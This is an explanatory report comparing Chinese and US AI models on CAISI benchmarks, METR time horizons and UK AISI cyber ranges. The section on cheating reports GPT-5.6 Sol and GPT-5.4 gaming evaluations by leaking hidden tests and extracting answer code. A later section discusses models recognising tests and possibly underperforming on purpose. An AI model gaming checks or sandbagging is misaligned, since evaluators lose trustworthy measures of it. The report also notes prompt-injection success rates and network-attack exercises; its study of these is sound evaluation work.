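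SWE-bench Verified also compresses differences near the top, partly because some of its tasks are faulty. If a tenth of all its tasks were impossible to pass, GPT-5.5's odds advantage over V4 on the rest would be just under 2 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 on the whole test. PortBench's figure is 4.5 to 1, so compression accounts for only part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Odds are a rough guide on PortBench, however, because it gives partial credit.

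The hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive are further evidence against the tuning theory. They are public, yet V4 scored about 39 points below GPT-5.5 on them. V4's weakness therefore extends to difficult agentic tasks that anyone could have trained on.

None of this rules out tuning. The contamination that OpenAI found may have inflated American scores on SWE-bench Verified too, and GPT-5.4 mini may do worse on unfamiliar tasks for a different reason, such as its size. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified also differ in the work they require, not only in whether their tasks are public. A better test would use new bugs of the same type and difficulty as the public ones, so that the only difference was whether a model could have seen them.

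### GLM-5.2 and the six-month lag

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

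The six-month lag can't be compared directly with V4's eight-month lag, because the newer fit used 15 benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics, and none in abstract reasoning. If CAISI still weighted domains equally, the agentic domains now made up half the total instead of two-fifths. It's hard to know whether the change lengthened or shortened the lag. V4 had done poorly on ARC-AGI-2 compared with GPT-5.5, but the lag depends on how older American models did on that benchmark.

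GLM-5.2 and V4 have eight benchmarks in common, and their scores are close. GLM-5.2 was ahead on six, but only its seven-point lead on the hacking puzzles was clearly larger than the likely error, and V4's score there was an estimate. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was two points behind, and each model's score had a standard error of about five points. The two lags imply that GLM-5.2 is better than V4 by as much as GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5, but these scores are thin evidence for a gap that large.

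The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, then four months old, on cyber tasks, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrow cyber tasks. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6.

### Settings that can change a re-test

The GLM-5.2 assessment describes several choices a tester has to make even when every model has the same scaffold. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model that stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. To check that the compression did little harm to performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, AIME 2026.

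The wording of a prompt had a larger effect. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that requests an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, so a 10% drop would have left it at about 89%, slightly below GPT-5.4 mini. On a test where all the leading models score above 90%, a prompt's format instructions can affect scores more than differences in mathematical ability do.

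For the capability tests, CAISI also chose to use versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the separate filters that block certain requests. Developers often supply such versions to CAISI under testing agreements, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

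Removing the filters avoided the refusals that complicated Moonshot's comparisons, but it also meant CAISI measured something closer to the underlying models than to the products on sale. Customers using the public versions could find a smaller gap, especially in cyber work. CAISI turned the filters back on when it tested how well the models resist misuse.

### Evaluations before and after

CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. In December it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55% for V3.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4. CAISI did not express the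 overall gap in months in either announcement.

CAISI's later assessments were narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, a week after Kimi K3's release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. GLM-5.2 therefore appears to be the latest Chinese model for which CAISI has published an estimate of general capability. CAISI's figures cannot be used to confirm or refute the claim that Kimi K3 nearly closed the gap in general capability.

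### Private tests and a national interest

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or rerun it on V4. Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time even in public tests, as OpenAI found with coding tests. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used are also not public, though they belong to ARC Prize and some outside companies may have seen them.

CAISI's main answer is that it fixed its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests by their results. Fixing the suite guards against dropping tests on which a Chinese model did well, but it cannot show that the suite was balanced. CAISI can also change the suite between evaluations, as it did with this one. It could make the commitment easier to check by publishing the list of tests and their weights before each evaluation. It has promised a fuller description of PortBench.

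The other seven benchmarks are public, so critics can at least see how much the results depend on the private ones. The large gap on the hacking puzzles would remain if CAISI removed PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The gaps in science and mathematics are small.

CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead. The Decoder commented that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and there are grounds for the suspicion. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's announcement of the first results quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that they showed "American AI dominates".

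However, some of CAISI's findings favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it reported that it had tried 31 public attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's tasks, and none had succeeded against GLM-5.2, though the model was still weaker than closed American models against attacks tailored to it. In 2025 CAISI had found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey such instructions.

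It is also unclear which result would suit the US government, because a long lead supports Lutnick's boast while a short one supports calls for tighter controls. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 to warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. NIST put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

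### One scaffold for all

CAISI argues that using the same scaffold and token budgets for every model makes the results comparable. It concedes that its set-up probably explains why its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. If the set-up lowered every model's score equally, the lag would hardly change. Experiments with scaffolds suggest that the effect varies between models, but they don't show that it favours either country.

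CAISI's ReAct agent might lower the score of a Chinese model trained in another scaffold more than it lowers the scores of its American rivals. But American models can also do badly in a ReAct scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Starace's experiment.

CAISI used only one scaffold for each test, so its data do not show how the ranking would change in another. The 28-point interval around V4's score therefore excludes the effect of scaffold choice, which Hardy and colleagues found to be a major source of error in model rankings. Running even one of the agentic benchmarks in a second scaffold would give some idea of how large that effect is.

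### The choice of a model for comparing costs

CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The rule limits how much V4 can appear to save, because it excludes the expensive American models from the comparison. A company that would otherwise use GPT-5.5 might save much more by switching to V4, though it would get a weaker agent. CAISI's choice is still reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest model at V4's level. GPT-5.4 mini's combined score was 51 points lower than V4's, which is barely within the margin of error.

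Prices per token also matter differently for agents than for chatbots, because agents send so much repeated input. These are the prices that CAISI used, per million tokens:

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

The earlier invented attempt, with 400,000 tokens of new input, 19.6 million of repeated input and 300,000 of output, would cost about $2.02 with V4 and $3.12 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 is cheaper even though its price for new input is more than twice as high. A real comparison also depends on how many tokens each model needs, so CAISI measured the full cost of each task. It counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. It also excluded PortBench because the method could not yet handle partial credit.

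In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found that the Chinese model was usually cheaper.

### Whether the gap is widening

The trend lines in CAISI's report on V4 move apart, which suggests that American models are improving faster. The Decoder pointed out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. The two measures use different tests, but they could show different trends even with identical results because their scales differ.

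Suppose the best Chinese and American models score 50% and 60% on a test one year, and 90% and 95% the next. On an index that averages percentages, the gap shrinks from ten points to five. On CAISI's scale, the gap grows, because the American model's odds advantage rises from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1. Both descriptions are correct. The index measures how many more tasks the leader completes, while CAISI's scale is more sensitive to how rarely it fails, which may matter more for agents that have to get many steps right in a row.

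The trend lines are also uncertain. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI fitted each line only to models that set a new national record, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with a reasoning mode. This left few points for each country. CAISI drew a 95% confidence band around each line, but these bands don't directly test the difference between the two slopes, which determines whether the gap is widening.

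Tom's Hardware reported that by late November 2026 the Artificial Analysis index also showed a large gap, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added. The older Kimi K3 had scored higher on the July version than K3.1 Pro did in November, so the November figures do not show how much of the gap came from American progress and how much from the new tests.

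## Task length measured in human working time

METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them. This unit is more familiar than points on an index, where a gap has no obvious meaning outside the underlying tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

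An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took during quality checks.

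The people METR times are new to each project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work takes an expert.

METR then tests each model in four steps:

1. It tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with capability.
2. It runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, which takes about 1,000 runs.
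3. It searches the runs for signs of cheating, both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. It also checks that the token budget was large enough.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the length of the task.

The separate development set keeps METR from tuning a scaffold to the tasks that count.

One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = σ(slope × log₂(horizon / task length))

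Item response theory uses the same function σ, but with an estimated difficulty instead of the logarithm of human time. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed about 65% of the time on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported similar figures for GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

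The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, so a two-hour horizon on these tasks doesn't imply the same horizon in office work or science.

### Converting a ratio into a lag

If the leader's horizon doubles every four months, it was half its present length four months ago and a quarter of it eight months ago. The backward-looking lag is therefore:

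lag in months = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

A fourfold ratio between two time horizons is two doublings, which is a lag of eight months if horizons double every four months and 14 months if they double every seven. The estimated lag can therefore depend as much on the assumed doubling time as on the horizons themselves.

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for the original data, which went back to 2019. For the more recent trend, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. A backward-looking lag should be based on the leader's pace while it moved from the follower's level to its own, which may differ from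 both its long-run average and its latest pace.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend would still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, because the lengths of those tasks would be too short. The blogger lacked the data to check this.

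### Kimi K2 Thinking and its American rivals

METR has measured several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The most recent in its records is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among recent evaluations. The table compares it with leading American models on the older task suite, Time Horizon 1.0. In each range for Kimi's lag, the lower figure assumes that time horizons double every four months, and the upper figure assumes every seven months.

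| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Kimi's lag at 50% | Kimi's lag at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.0 to 8.7 months | 4.2 to 7.4 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 6.3 to 11.0 months | 5.7 to 9.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9.3 to 16.2 months | 4.7 to 8.2 months |

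Opus 4.5 had by far the longest 50% horizon, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 could complete some very long tasks but was less dependable on short ones, and Kimi's lag behind Opus 4.5 is about twice as long at 50% as at 80%. Which success rate matters more depends on how the agent is used. A company that checks every result might care more about the 50% horizon, while one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would need 80% or higher.

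Comparing models with similar horizons gives an estimate of the gap that doesn't require a doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, almost the same as Kimi K2 Thinking's. Kimi reached that level about eight and a half months later, a somewhat longer gap than the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

An earlier comparison had a similar result. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models comparable in autonomous capabilities to frontier models from late 2024.

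However, *How to game the METR plot* objected that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, too few to support conclusions about the United States and China. Its example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to four. The curve smooths this sudden drop into a horizon of 59 minutes. With 14 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, even if METR knows the model's success rate on each task exactly.

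The same ratio between two horizons may also reflect a larger difference in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

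This makes the 80% figures in the table harder to interpret than the 50% ones. Kimi's 12 minutes is within the flat range and the American models' figures are within or just above it, so a small difference in ability could produce a large ratio. The 50% horizons are all above 30 minutes, where Fithian found an almost straight line.

Errors that affect both models matter less, because they cancel in the ratio of the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error moved Kimi's and GPT-5's horizons by the same factor, the lag between them would stay the same. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, depending on the model. Even if the leader's horizon rose by 47% and the follower's by 28%, the lag would grow by only about 0.8 months at a four-month doubling time.

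### The gap in coverage

In January 2026, METR replaced its older task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks and runs on different testing software (METR, 2026). Kimi K2 Thinking has no time horizon on the new suite. The August 2026 copy of METR's page shows eight American models added after Kimi K2 Thinking, but no Chinese ones. It gives no horizons for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so METR's data could not be used to check CAISI's estimates for the first two or Moonshot's claims about the third.

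The same page also listed three American models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3, as having no horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize models it needs to assess for risks from autonomous AI. An evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks.

Open-weight models also pose a practical difficulty because METR needs a host that runs them reliably and correctly. The host must also keep none of the data it receives, since many of the test tasks are private.

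METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking through Novita AI, a company that hosts open models, so the 58-minute horizon applies to Novita's version of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that such services sometimes run compressed versions. METR could instead run the weights itself on rented servers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but about 1,000 long runs of a model as large as Kimi K3 would require a lot of hardware.

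### Running a weaker model twice

Chinese models are often cheap, so a buyer might hope to make up for a shorter horizon by running one twice. If two independent runs each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)², so a model needs only a 29% chance in each run to reach 50% overall. On the curve implied by Kimi K2 Thinking's two horizons, its success rate is 29% for tasks of about 158 minutes. Two runs of Kimi would then nearly match one run of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon was 173 minutes.

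The calculation fails because runs on the same task are not independent in the way it assumes. If a task is beyond a model, the second attempt usually fails as well. METR gives figures for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks:

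| Share of tasks | Success in one run | At least one success in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| One-third, always solved | 100% | 100% |
| One-third, sometimes solved | 50% | 75% |
| One-third, never solved | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 50% | 58% |

A second run adds eight points, a third of the gain that the simple formula predicts. Unlimited runs would raise the total only to 67%. The true ceiling may be a little higher, because some tasks in the bottom third may be solvable with many attempts, though not with two. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six of METR's runs about half the time.

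These proportions are for GPT-5, and Kimi K2 Thinking's could differ. But METR's results for individual tasks suggest a similar problem. Kimi almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, including ones that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could solve.

The buyer must also recognise the successful run. In software this may be easy, because automatic tests can identify the working version. Without such a check, choosing between the two results at random brings the success rate back to 50%. The owner of the stronger model can also run it twice, which restores some of the difference.

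### Tasks longer than 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A horizon estimate is well supported when the model solves many shorter tasks and fails many longer ones. Near the top of the suite there are few longer tasks, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

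The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. The original study gave people at most eight hours per task, so METR could not have timed a 16-hour task in the same way.

This limits how well the suite could measure the current American lead, even if METR tested every Chinese model. If a Chinese model had a horizon of four hours and the best American model had one above 16, the ratio would be at least four. At a four-month doubling time, that means a lag of at least eight months, but the data would set no upper limit. If both countries' best models were above 16 hours, the suite could not reliably rank them.

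METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers public models and work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added far longer tasks, whose human times are estimated rather than measured, and more open-ended tasks.

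Some of the new tasks call for judgment, and the models did worse on these than on coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks broaden the measure, but people have to grade some of them, and two human graders are more likely to disagree than two runs of a grading program.

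Time horizons are much shorter when measured on developers' own work than on METR's tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through those two figures gives a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours. In June, METR's standard method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of more than 11 hours.

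In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such differences as evidence that METR's trend greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. But the two measures count human time differently. OpenAI's estimates presumably assume a researcher who knows the project, while METR times newcomers, who need longer for the same work. That explains some of the difference, but messier tasks probably explain more, since METR has found that agents do worse on them.

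A comparison between countries depends mainly on whether real work lowers every model's horizon by the same factor. If it does, the ratio between the countries' horizons and the lag between them stay the same. Nobody has published figures like OpenAI's for a Chinese developer, so there is no way to check.

### When a model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

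METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, the choice of rule makes a difference of more than 18 months, over twice CAISI's estimate of the American lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even under the standard rule, the interval from five to 40 hours spans three doublings, or a year.

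Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, which an independent test is meant to check.

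The problem had appeared before, on a smaller scale, with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, reports that the model had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if its exploits counted. That difference equals nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Chinese models cheat as well, and PulseAugur mentions some attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models in METR's 2025 tests. If models from one country cheated more, the standard rule would lower their time horizons more. METR says that prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a fair comparison would need the same wording and equally careful review for every model.

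### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety testing laboratory in Singapore, published a comparison of Chinese and American models.

Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level in a few months. He gave a score of nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gave 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 39% for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. *Evaluating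 AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a public event about the findings, gave 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The press accounts differ on what the percentages mean. The Next Web wrote that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in most cases. Chow's definition covers only recognition, and he presents changed behaviour as a possible consequence. The event announcement says only that Kimi showed awareness in 60% of test instances. Recognising a test is much weaker evidence of a problem than behaving differently because of it.

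The scores may also depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. The researchers could tell that DeepSeek V4 Pro thought its scenario was probably fictional because it wrote this in its reasoning. A model that thought the same but didn't write it down might have received a lower score, so the 17% score is not proof that DeepSeek's model was less aware than Moonshot's.

Neo Research's scenarios test how a model behaves under threat, while METR's tasks test whether it can finish a piece of work. Awareness of being tested could still affect a time horizon in either direction. A model that suspects a test might look for the hidden scorer, which would raise its score if nobody caught it, or it might underperform on purpose. Researchers could check this directly by giving each model the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and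 comparing the success rates.

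## Simulated cyber exercises

Government institutes have tested American models and the three Chinese models missing from METR's data (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) on a cyber exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Governments watch this field closely because an agent that can break into computer networks is a security threat whichever country built it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable one.

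Cyber tasks also suit automatic scoring. Many require an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, and a program can check whether it succeeded.

### How "The Last Ones" works

A cyber range is a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. UK AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

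The agent uses a standard ReAct scaffold that condenses earlier text, so an attempt can run to 100 million tokens. That is 40 times the 2.5 million that UK AISI allows on most of its "narrow" tasks, which test one cyber skill at a time.

UK AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reach the end. An agent that finishes three attempts out of ten and stops at step 10 in the others averages 16.6 steps. Another agent might have almost the same average without ever finishing.

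The leading models usually get ten attempts each, but some older models get fewer. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had five full-length attempts.

### Kimi K3 and the American models

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The table also includes two results from UK AISI's April report.

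| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 22 | 3 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading US models in their text. On a UK AISI chart from the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol was first and Claude Mythos 5 second, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

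The institutes gave no margin of error for the average of 17, but the one full completion allows a rough estimate. The other nine attempts must have averaged about 15.3 steps. Even if they all stopped at the same point, the standard error would be about 1.7 steps, and it was probably larger. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by 11.5 steps, which is too large a gap to be chance, but its one-step lead over Opus 4.6 could easily be chance.

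Full completions are a noisier measure. On an exact test, a difference between one completion and seven would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one between one and six about 6% of the time. Results for a single model also move. GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten attempts in UK AISI's first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and three in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

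That later report also gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. Chance could explain this increase too, but the new version also finished UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before.

Kimi K3's average falls between those of Opus 4.6, released in February, and the first Mythos Preview, announced in April, which suggests a lag of about three to five months on this range. The institutes did not convert the result into months themselves, and this estimate assumes that UK AISI's set-up did not change between April and July.

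The institutes' other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It measures how far an agent gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the highest level on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

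CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Chance would rarely produce a three-point change, so the set-up may have changed, but the change is less than half Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's overall score on CAISI's cyber scale comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'.

### What 17 steps out of 32 means

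Kimi K3 completed 53% of the steps on average. The steps are checkpoints in a largely sequential chain and differ in the work they require, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Later steps tend to need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so completing 53% of the steps does not mean having 53% of the capability needed to finish.

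The number would be misleading even if every step were equally hard. Suppose that an agent completes each step with probability q and that its attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of steps is then q + q² + … + q³², and the chance of finishing is q³². These values of q would produce the reported averages:

| | Average steps | Chance of failing at each step (1 − q) | Chance of finishing |
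|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 7.8% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4.2% | 25% |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 0.7% | 80% |

In this simple model, Kimi K3 gets 60% as far as the US leaders but is about six times as likely to fail at any given step. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Both Kimi K3 and the US leaders finished less often in the real tests than the model predicts. Harder later steps could explain this, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

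The average also does not show why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell from the scores whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning and acting over a long task. Only a lack of that planning and acting ability would be evidence of a general weakness in agentic work.

### A lag of four to seven months

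In July UK AISI also published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It put the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, with difficulty levels from technically minded beginner to expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

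On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. V4 Pro therefore lags by more than seven months on this range, so UK AISI's headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The agreement is useful because CAISI used different tests, chiefly ExploitBench and the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the puzzles, with a standard error of about three points. Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on them in the earlier assessment of V4.

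Both open models lagged further on the long exercise than on short tasks, so short tests may overstate their ability as agents. However, UK AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks, because it has many narrow tasks and few ranges. It also thinks its set-up slightly understates the ability of open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The lag can differ between capabilities, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber but six months behind overall. The lag may also grow again. UK AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

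The open models were much cheaper. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus attempt therefore cost as much as about 71 attempts with V4 Pro, though repeated attempts may all stall at the same step.

### Why testers turn safeguards off

In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the institutes turned off the closed US models' filters, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. Otherwise, a filter might stop an agent at step 3 even if the model could go much further. A government that wants to know what a model could do if someone got around its filters needs the score without them.

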